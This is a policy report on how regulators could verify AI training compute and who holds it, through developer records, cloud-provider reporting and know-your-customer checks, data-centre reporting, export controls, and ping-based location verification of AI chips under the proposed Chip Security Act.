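Better energy data may not come soon. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex prioritized a review of the compute threshold over energy-reporting rules.

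Erben and colleagues acknowledge that none of these comparisons can detect fraud by a developer whose records are false but consistent. Agreement between two estimates is good evidence against a mistake, but much weaker evidence against deception when one company supplied the inputs to both. To verify the figures directly, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

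### Evidence from outside the developer's records

A regulator can test a model without relying on the developer's paperwork. Scaling laws, which are found by experiment, describe how a model's prediction errors fall as developers use more compute, data and parameters. Those errors help to predict scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Erben and colleagues suggest working backwards from a model's scores to the amount of compute probably used to train it.

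Meta's experience shows that the forward prediction can work well. Before training its largest model, Meta trained many small ones, each with at most 10²² FLOP. It used these and its older Llama 2 models to forecast the large model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the forecast was only slightly too low, although the large model used thousands of times more compute than the small ones.

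A regulator would be in a worse position than Meta, which knew its own data and methods. Training methods also improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a regulator that judged a new model against models 18 months older would overestimate its compute about fourfold. A surprisingly high score might mean that the developer under-reported its compute, but the developer might instead have had better data or distilled a stronger model. Erben and colleagues would therefore use such results to decide which models to investigate. They also warn that developers can manipulate benchmark results.

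Erben and colleagues also consider whistleblowing as a check. Employees of developers and cloud providers may know about a false figure or an unreported training run that no document reveals. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, people who report breaches of the Act are covered by the EU's 2019 directive protecting those who report breaches of EU law. Erben and colleagues describe a programme that would let employees report anonymously through secure channels and would give those who named themselves confidentiality and protection from retaliation. They leave it to the regulator to decide whether the directive is enough for this purpose.

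Whistleblowing seems the most likely of these checks to expose a developer whose records are false but consistent, because an employee may know what really happened. It is also the least dependable, since a regulator can't schedule it and the absence of complaints proves very little. Someone who works on one part of a training run may know that a figure is wrong without knowing the right one, so a report may only help the regulator decide where to look.

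### Correct, perhaps, but not complete

If a developer is honest, its declared figure is probably correct to well within a factor of two. That is accurate enough to tell a company that trains with 10²⁶ FLOP from one that trains with 10²⁵, but not to rank close rivals. Suppose one company declares 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another 6 × 10²⁵, each with the 30 per cent margin that the Commission allows. The first company's true total could be as high as 5.2 × 10²⁵ and the second's as low as 4.2 × 10²⁵, so the assessor couldn't be sure which had used more. Comparisons across countries are even harder, because developers in other countries may have counted different work.

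Completeness is the bigger problem, because comparing two estimates of a declared run can't reveal an undeclared one. Benchmark scores can help only if the regulator has access to the model, which rules out many models that companies use only internally. Even a provider that fully follows the European Commission's rules leaves out failed experiments, exploratory research and the compute it uses to serve customers. Those exclusions make sense for judging how capable one model might be, but they mean that adding up a company's declared training runs would understate its computing power, possibly by a lot. To find the rest, an assessor would need records from whoever runs the data centres, or perhaps one day from the chips themselves.

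## What would reports from data centres and cloud providers show?

A developer's report covers one model. Data-centre operators and cloud providers could tell a government how large a cluster is, where it is located, who rents it, and what kind of work customers run on it. They already have much of this information because they need it to build, power and charge for their machines. Their records also cover work that a developer's training total leaves out.

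### The size and location of clusters

Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked, directed the Commerce Department to require any person or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department set other criteria, a cluster counted as large if its machines were in a single data centre, had network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform 10²⁰ FLOP/s in theory.

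At the precision Meta used to train Llama 3.1, an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so 10²⁰ FLOP/s is the combined peak of about 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak, such a cluster would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the order's threshold for reporting a model, in about 29 days. In effect, the order required reports on clusters that could train a reportable model within a month.

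Developers can wait longer than that. Erben and colleagues put a typical training run at two to six months. At the same efficiency, 20,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 145 days, which is within that range. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 study of how cloud providers could help enforce AI rules, Heim, Fist and colleagues accepted that the order's threshold was too high to catch every cluster capable of frontier training. They still expected reporting under it to reveal the country's most significant AI infrastructure to the US government.

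Owners would also have needed a common way to measure speed. Data Center Dynamics pointed out in *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* that the order didn't specify a precision. With half as many bits per number, about 50,000 H100s would have reached the threshold.

Outsiders can sometimes find large sites from satellite images and permits, but an owner's report would give the site's computing power directly. The report would also be easier to check than a declared training total, because inspectors can visit the site and count the chips. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, backed by a registry of advanced chip sales and transfers.

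The reports would identify whoever acquired, built or possessed a cluster, but someone else may be using it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent. It adds that a machine's location doesn't determine who owns it or can use it, since many machines are available to cloud customers and some belong to companies based in other countries.

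### What energy reports leave out

The reports that data centre operators file on their sites today are mostly about energy. The EU requires these reports from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity. According to Heim and colleagues, they cover installed power, energy use, data traffic, the amount of data stored and processed, temperature settings, and the use of waste heat and renewable energy.

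The EU's 500-kilowatt threshold is low enough to cover almost any commercial site that could train a frontier model. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 H100s need 25 megawatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so 500 kilowatts would supply about 400 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak performance, those would take about two years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. But the reports also cover many sites that have nothing to do with AI, and none of the listed items shows how many AI chips a site has, who rents them or which models run on them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run. Only a minority of them contain AI chips, and the exact number is unknown.

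A bill in the US Congress would at least separate AI sites from others. Representative Don Beyer introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act in June 2026, with Representative Nanette Barragán as co-sponsor. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), it would cover sites above 50 megawatts that house equipment for training or running AI. Operators would report the full range of these sites' environmental impacts annually to the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish everything except confidential commercial information. A 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary.

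By the same arithmetic, 50 megawatts could supply up to 40,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 72 days. The executive order's 100,000 H100s would draw about 125 megawatts before cooling, so the bill would cover considerably smaller sites than the order. But an environmental report is a poor guide to computing power, because newer chips do more work per watt, so two sites that use the same amount of electricity can differ greatly in speed. Broadband Breakfast does not mention any duty in the bill to report chips, tenants or models.

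Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists another bill, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would have the Energy Secretary publish quarterly reports on AI data centres. Its main purpose is to halt their construction until Congress passes certain safeguards. Neither bill has much time left in this Congress, but Democrats take control of the House in January, and Broadband Breakfast expects mandatory environmental reporting to be actively debated there.

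### Who rents the chips?

Cloud providers can connect a cluster to the company that uses it because they have to know whom to bill. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government build on this by requiring know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks use to establish who their customers are and who ultimately owns them. Cloud providers would run these checks on customers whose compute use approached a set threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount of compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, so that the requirement would affect only a handful of customers.

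Providers charge for each chip by the hour, so they can estimate a customer's total FLOP from the bill without looking at the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest warning customers when they reach, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the identity checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few customers to get that far unnoticed, since anyone who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff.

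The provider would collect a corporate customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, and lists of directors and board members. It would identify the company's beneficial owners, meaning the people who substantially control it or own at least 25 per cent of it. It would check these details against official registries, ask in broad terms what the compute was for, and, where relevant, investigate any company to which the customer sublet the compute. Investigating these companies would help identify who trained a model, because the provider's direct customer may be a reseller. The FRONTIER Act's ownership statement would name more owners, since its cut-off for privately held companies is 5 per cent, but it would not link them to any chips.

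Most of this information would stay with the provider. Egan and Heim would have providers keep records and report only the customers that match a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Warning signs might include strong links to a country of concern, an unclear source of funding, and a request for far more compute than developers typically use for leading models. Reports of unusually large requests would help in assessing who holds power, because they might reveal a company about to pull ahead. But a well-known American laboratory that rented the usual amount might never appear in a report, so the government wouldn't automatically have figures for comparing the main companies.

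The history of banking suggests that providers might ignore reporting rules if nobody enforced them. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. According to Egan and Heim, reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

#### Foreign customers

Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. By default, this covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster that met the 10²⁰ FLOP/s test. Under the Federal Register text, the report had to include only the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, unless the department asked for more. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have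 had to supply the same information. American developers were to report their own training runs, but the order did not require their cloud providers to file reports that could be used to check them.

The department proposed its rules in January 2024. Heim and colleagues explain that the rules would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all foreign customers, not just those training large models. Critics objected that such a broad check would do little to stop hackers, would harm privacy and would put American cloud companies at a disadvantage. The idea of identity checks came from an order Trump issued in 2021, but the instruction to collect reports on training runs came from Biden's order and ended with it.

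Export controls could produce another record of foreign customers. BIS restricts exports of advanced chips to certain countries, but Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS doesn't treat cloud computing services as exports. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote use of controlled items and penalise violations. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, this power would apply where remote use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

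The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senators had announced their own version in December, when Senator McCormick's office (2025) called the lack of any licensing power over remote training a security gap. After the House vote, Latham & Watkins reported that the bill was awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee. It was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

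The bill would give BIS a licensing power but wouldn't create a register of customers. If BIS used the power, it could learn from licence applications which foreign companies wanted to use which chips, but it would learn nothing about American companies. How strictly it used the power would also affect what it could see. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access through the cloud, partly because a cloud provider knows how much compute each customer uses and can cut off access at any time, whereas the United States can't recall a chip after export. A ban might lead Chinese companies to build their own capacity or rent it elsewhere, where American providers couldn't monitor its use.

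### What are the customers running?

Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers to find out what they already record. The table summarises their findings.

| Type of record | Examples | Do providers have it? | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is |
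| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | How much compute the customer had |
| Measurements of the cluster | Electricity use, traffic between machines | Yes | What kind of work the chips did, and how much |
| Measurements inside each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | The same, more precisely |
| Contents of the work | Code, data, training settings | No, and they normally can't inspect it | Which model and which data the customer used |

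A customer that asks to rent tens of thousands of AI chips on one fast network is probably planning a large training run. The provider's measurements could strengthen that guess, because chips in a large training run tend to stay busy at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in characteristic patterns.

Researchers have had some success in sorting computing jobs automatically. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on an MIT dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, that distinguished AI jobs using ten different model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. Sorting jobs on commercial clouds would be harder, because most of this research used jobs that the researchers had set up themselves and run on only a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5 per cent error rate, or about 50 errors in every 1,000 jobs, might be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Heim and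 colleagues also accept that a determined customer could disguise its work, so providers would have to keep improving their methods.

#### Why the records give only an upper bound

Suppose a customer rents 50,000 H100s for 60 days. At 40 per cent of peak, the chips would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP. The bill would be the same whether the customer used all of that for one training run, divided it among ten smaller ones, or spent the two months answering users' questions. The total therefore gives only an upper limit on the size of any single run on those chips. Egan and Heim note that developers refine their models as they go, so total use may be two to four times the actual training compute. On that assumption, the final run in this example would have taken between 2.6 × 10²⁵ and 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

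The limit also depends on how close the chips ran to their full theoretical speed. To be sure the limit isn't too low, a regulator would have to assume that they ran at that speed throughout, which gives 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The provider's measurements could narrow this range. But Heim and colleagues point out that even a measured count of operations is only an upper bound for a particular piece of work, because some of the operations may have served another purpose.

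Cloud records can therefore show that a developer's declared figure is too high, but regulators mainly worry about figures that are too low. If a developer declared 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, but had paid for enough cloud computing to perform 10²⁶, the AI Office would have good reason to ask what the rest was for, but no proof that the declaration was false. Erben and colleagues still consider the method worthwhile because the evidence comes from the cloud provider instead of the developer.

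Someone assessing power may find total compute more useful than the size of any one run. The total includes experiments and inference as well as training, so it comes closer to the amount of compute a company controls. Heim and colleagues note that when the chips are used for inference, the amount of compute also reflects how many copies of a model are running and how fast they work. The provider still wouldn't know which model a customer was running, which could be the customer's own or one whose weights another developer had published.

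### Work in other countries and on other clouds

A government can easily compel reports only from providers within its reach. Erben and colleagues report that about 75 per cent of data centres lie outside Europe, so the AI Office would need either cooperation from other governments or a way to enforce EU law abroad. That figure counts data centres of every kind, and the share outside Europe is probably higher for AI computing. If the United States and China together had about 90 per cent of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, Europe and all other countries had only about 10 per cent. US authorities could compel reports on far more of the total, but not on China's share.

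Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary alternative, in which developers ask their cloud providers for records to prove they have complied. This would help an honest developer whose figures a regulator doubted, but a developer with an unreported training run would have no reason to ask for the records.

Many records would also be incomplete because developers use more than one cloud. When Heim and colleagues wrote, Anthropic had partnerships with both Amazon and Google, so neither company's records alone would have shown all the compute Anthropic used. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might also spread its work across providers to avoid scrutiny, but they think this would be difficult for a frontier model because few companies can supply enough chips.

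The obvious remedy, which both papers recommend, is for providers to share information about their largest customers. But because cloud companies compete with each other, antitrust law may restrict what they can share. Egan and Heim wanted the US authorities to publish guidance on what providers could share. They took some hope from an earlier official statement that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats would probably not raise antitrust concerns.

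### Developers that own their clouds

A bill from an independent cloud provider is good evidence partly because the customer will complain if it is overcharged and the provider doesn't want to undercharge. When Google trains a model in its own data centres, there is no customer to complain. Heim and colleagues see a similar problem where a developer and its provider have close financial ties, as OpenAI had with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. Both sides gain from rapid progress, so they have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

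A customer identification scheme might miss a developer that has its own data centres, because it isn't anybody's customer. Heim and colleagues would close this gap by treating the developer as a compute provider, with the same duties as a company that sells cloud services. Egan and Heim leave the question more open, and they think the Commerce Department would probably need a new executive order to cover in-house use.

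If the duty were extended, the developer would be reporting on itself. Its electricity and chip records might be more detailed than a declared FLOP total, but outsiders would have no independent records to check them against. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections, and rules to keep compute providers sufficiently independent of their customers. They note that financial regulators face a similar challenge with corporations that run their own banks.

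Ownership also matters to the republican question. A developer that rents its chips depends on a provider that could cut it off, which gives at least one other company some power over it. A developer with its own data centres does not have that constraint. Records from cloud providers would therefore be least trustworthy for some of the companies whose power is hardest to restrain.

### Privacy and trade secrets

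Cloud providers promise customers confidentiality, and some have designed services that make it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's data. Developers would object to any scheme that weakened these protections, since their code and training data are trade secrets. Providers can count chip-hours without seeing either, but Heim and colleagues concede that more detailed measurements could expose something about a customer's data. The count may also be sensitive, because a rival that learned how many chips a laboratory had rented could guess at the size of its next model.

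Identifying customers also raises concerns about personal data. Egan and Heim propose that providers collect the home addresses and identity numbers of key staff and beneficial owners. Under EU law, a company that gathers personal data for one purpose needs a legal basis to use them for another, and the EU's top court has struck down two agreements on data transfers to the United States. Foreign customers may worry about how American agencies would use their access. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used a foreign intelligence law to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. If customers moved to countries without reporting rules, the governments that had asked for the reports would have less information than before.

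A useful reporting scheme could be very narrow, applying only to the few customers that use enormous amounts of compute and relying mainly on information that providers already hold for billing. To reassure foreign customers, Heim and colleagues suggest that a US provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, perhaps in return for some exchange of information with Washington. They also warn that the cost of complying with burdensome rules could keep smaller providers out of the market and give the largest cloud companies even more power.

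Heim and colleagues also propose that providers tell the government about a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would protect the privacy of companies that follow the rules, but it would withhold the figures an assessor most needs, since a company can hold a dominant share of computing power without breaking any rule. The government could publish anonymous totals to show how unevenly compute is spread across companies. To find out which companies have the most, someone outside the cloud providers would have to see figures with names attached.

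## Can chips be made to show where they are?

Location verification is any method of confirming where a chip is after sale, and its main purpose so far is to catch smugglers. Since 2022, American export controls have limited which AI chips companies may sell to China and several other countries, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded them. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips.

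Smuggling also matters for assessing who holds power, because it makes one holder's capacity look smaller than it is and may make another's look larger. Comparisons between them can therefore be wrong even when every company has reported honestly.

### How much smuggling is there?

Smugglers may have taken more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner (2026) cites that estimate in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and equates it to one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers as of early 2026. If the smuggled chips were comparable to H100s, they would number more than four times those in a cluster that just met the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, though the smuggled chips are presumably spread over many sites.

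Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. US indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum. Epoch AI, a research group, and CNAS, a Washington think tank, have built statistical models to estimate the total. This is difficult because, as Jacob Feldgoise of CSET explains in the interview, nobody knows what share of the smuggling has gone undetected, and the total depends heavily on whether it is 50 or 90 per cent. If the known schemes had moved 50,000 chips, for example, the true total would be 100,000 at 50 per cent and 500,000 at 90 per cent.

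In an early model from CNAS (2023), a concerted effort could have brought China anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year, depending on which plausible assumptions were used. The top of that range was about 4 per cent of the AI chips that CNAS expected the world to produce in 2025. The newer estimate works out at about 225,000 chips a year. This is consistent with the older model, but the range is so wide that almost any estimate would be.

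The uncertainty comes partly from how companies sell chips. American firms design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, so US police and customs officers have few chances to intercept them. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at any of those sales. BIS looks for diversion through trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to overseas buyers. US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Those devices can help catch smugglers in transit, while location verification is meant to keep working after delivery.

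### Timing a reply

The method with the most support among researchers is ping-based location verification, also called delay-based verification. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, explains that a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

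The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, signals cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, and a server there gets a reply in 10 milliseconds. The chips might be in Malaysia or Indonesia, but they can't be in mainland China. Even Hainan, in China's far south, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would prove much less, because a good deal of southern China is within 1,000 km of Hanoi.

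Cable detours and network equipment delay a chip's reply, which can only make the chip look farther away than it is. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. No reply might mean that smugglers have the chip, that it has broken, or that its owner keeps it in a data centre with no outside connection. Investigators can follow up a failed check, but it doesn't prove that a chip was smuggled.

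CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A distance of 32 km adds only about a third of a millisecond to the round trip, so the method can be that accurate only when there is very little unexplained delay. In practice, it will often narrow a chip's location only to a country or region.

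The method may need no new hardware. AI chips can already communicate over networks, so Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update (new low-level software for the chip), according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Transformer reports successful demonstrations of the identity check on H100s. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an introductory paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found delay-based schemes the most promising of the methods it compared.

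### The CSET study

*Tracking AI Chips*, a report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen that CSET published in October 2026, is the fullest comparison of methods so far. It covers five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. The table lists the three main types of geolocation separately.

| Method | How it locates a chip | Meets all of CSET's criteria? |
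|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips in for checking | No |
| Video inspection | Inspectors look at the site remotely | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps track of the owner's chips | No |
| Geolocation by GPS | Satellites fix the chip's position | No |
| Geolocation by topology | The networks a chip connects to suggest where it is | No |
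| Geolocation by ping | The time a reply takes limits the distance | Yes |

To meet the criteria, a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner reports that all the methods that failed were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. Security matters because the people with the most reason to falsify a chip's location are the ones who have the chip. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, which for now means physical inspections or pings.

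To compare the cost of those two, Feldgoise and colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This result doesn't depend much on the particular numbers used in each scenario, although it could still be wrong if all the scenarios share a mistaken assumption. It also fits with other research on inspections. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes on-site visits as effective but labour-intensive and costly, and would keep them for high-risk exports. CSET similarly treats them as a supplement to pings that is especially useful for following up suspicious cases.

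The simulations compare two methods but don't establish how much smuggling either would prevent. Feldgoise expects location checks to help by giving BIS leads and by forcing smugglers to spend money evading them, but says the amount of smuggling they would deter is unknowable.

Feldgoise also says that pings have serious limitations. They can't reliably tell one data centre from another nearby, and Voltgrid News adds that they can't show who is using a chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could compromise the check. That weakness may be tolerable for export enforcement, where a cheap check is worth having if it catches some smugglers and raises costs for the rest. It is a bigger problem for an assessor who needs to know where chips actually are, because the people best able to hide chips hold the ones the assessor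 most needs to find.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location verification for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and a House version followed that month. The bill originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to one year and listed methods that companies could use. Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), drafted that August, would have added the measure to the annual defence bill, but the Act did not become law. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

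The committee's text defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as one based on software, firmware, hardware or physical security. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the first example on its list: "periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end-user's approved destination". The version that Huizenga offered for this year's defence bill on 28 June has the same wording and lists three more options. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would also permit:

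- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the US, one of its subsidiaries, or another organisation that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable
- "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server"
- any other mechanism that the Secretary decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a country of concern.

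The Secretary would choose among them and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Audits and pings correspond to the two methods that passed CSET's tests. An attestation is weaker evidence because it is a company's word. However, the amendment would accept one from an American company only if it kept continuous and secure control of the chips.

#### An optional register

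Under Huizenga's amendment, the Commerce Department may, but need not, keep a record of exported chips, including the location and current end-user of each. It could require anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing the chips to supply the information. This is the most useful provision for assessing who holds AI capability, because the record would link chips to organisations as well as places, which a ping can't do. However, the end-user might be a cloud provider with hundreds of customers.

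Rehman, a blogger who cautions that the post is not deeply researched, argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because it might later help to verify an international treaty. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", since companies can more easily evade inspections they can predict. Another objection is to the deadlines. If Congress passed the Act this December, the basic requirement might not apply until December 2027, and any enhanced mechanisms might not be compulsory until about the end of 2030.

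The June amendment is weaker than the committee's text in at least one respect. The committee would have made the Commerce Department require reports to BIS whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Under the amendment, the department's rule "may include" that requirement. Without those reports, the government might not learn which chips were missing. The amendment also lets the department waive the whole scheme, on certain conditions, if the scheme burdens American competitiveness too much.

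Money is not the main obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031.

#### Where the bill stands

The defence bill is the Act's best chance of becoming law, because Congress almost always passes one. The House passed its version in July while the Senate's was stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators might include in their version (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Rehman wrote on 18 November that negotiations were continuing and that the final text was due in December. At the end of the month, Voltgrid News reported that lawmakers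 were still weighing the Act. If they leave it out and don't pass it separately, it will lapse with this Congress on 3 January.

### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the idea in private technical discussions by saying "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account would be weak evidence by itself.

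Nvidia's products are better evidence. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that the software could indicate which country the chips were in, but that Nvidia would not say at the time whether it could prevent smuggling. The software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

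Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary tool, but Nvidia is making it compulsory for some customers. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that the software is free. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that customers can use it to prove their chips' identity and location in BIS audits.

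On feasibility, the bill's supporters now have the stronger case. Nvidia can hardly require its customers to use such software while its trade association calls the whole idea infeasible. But nobody has shown that the software works across the whole industry or against customers who are trying to get around it by deception. The 100,000 chips are less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has given no start date, no list of chip models and no penalty for refusing. The system relies on signed statements of identity that work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so it could not cover the many older H100s abroad. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang made modest claims for the software, telling the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that government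 and industry would have to work together.

### Is it safe?

Other objections concern security. A feature that lets an outsider check on a chip might also let an outsider spy on it or switch it off. Nvidia's slogan on the subject is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill explicitly forbids such features.

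That reply slightly overstates what the bill says. In the June version, nothing in it "may be construed to direct" the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofencing mechanism (which would restrict where a chip could work), or anything that meaningfully undermines the chip's cybersecurity. The bill therefore doesn't order the government to require these features, but it doesn't ban them either. A ping needs none of them, because the chip only has to answer a signal and prove its identity. The amendment also rules out reading the bill as an order to physically change hardware for location checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that companies, not the government, would do the verifying, and that owners of data centres with no outside connection could have on-site audits instead.

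China's government has raised similar concerns. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Whether the fear is justified or not, it gives Chinese buyers a reason to prefer Chinese chips, which American location checks would not cover.

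They would also miss some of the ways China gets chips from abroad. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huizenga's amendment would require a manufacturer to verify the location of chips only if it had also designed them.

### What would an assessor learn?

A successful ping would tell an assessor which country or region a chip was in, and a good one would locate it to within a few tens of kilometres. It would not identify the chip's user or the model running on it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The location would be correct in both cases. At Huang's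 hearing, the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, mentioned reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check would not flag those chips, because they are where they should be.

Location data could still improve estimates of China's computing power. Suppose exporters sent a million chips to Southeast Asia and reliable checks confirmed that 900,000 were there. At most 100,000 of those chips could then be in China, and probably fewer, because some would be broken or offline. That would be much better than today's estimates, which depend on guessing how much smuggling has gone undetected. But the limit would apply only to chips subject to the checks. The Chip Security Act would apply when a company exports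 a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it doesn't clearly cover chips already in place abroad. Estimates of the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 would still rely mostly on statistical models.

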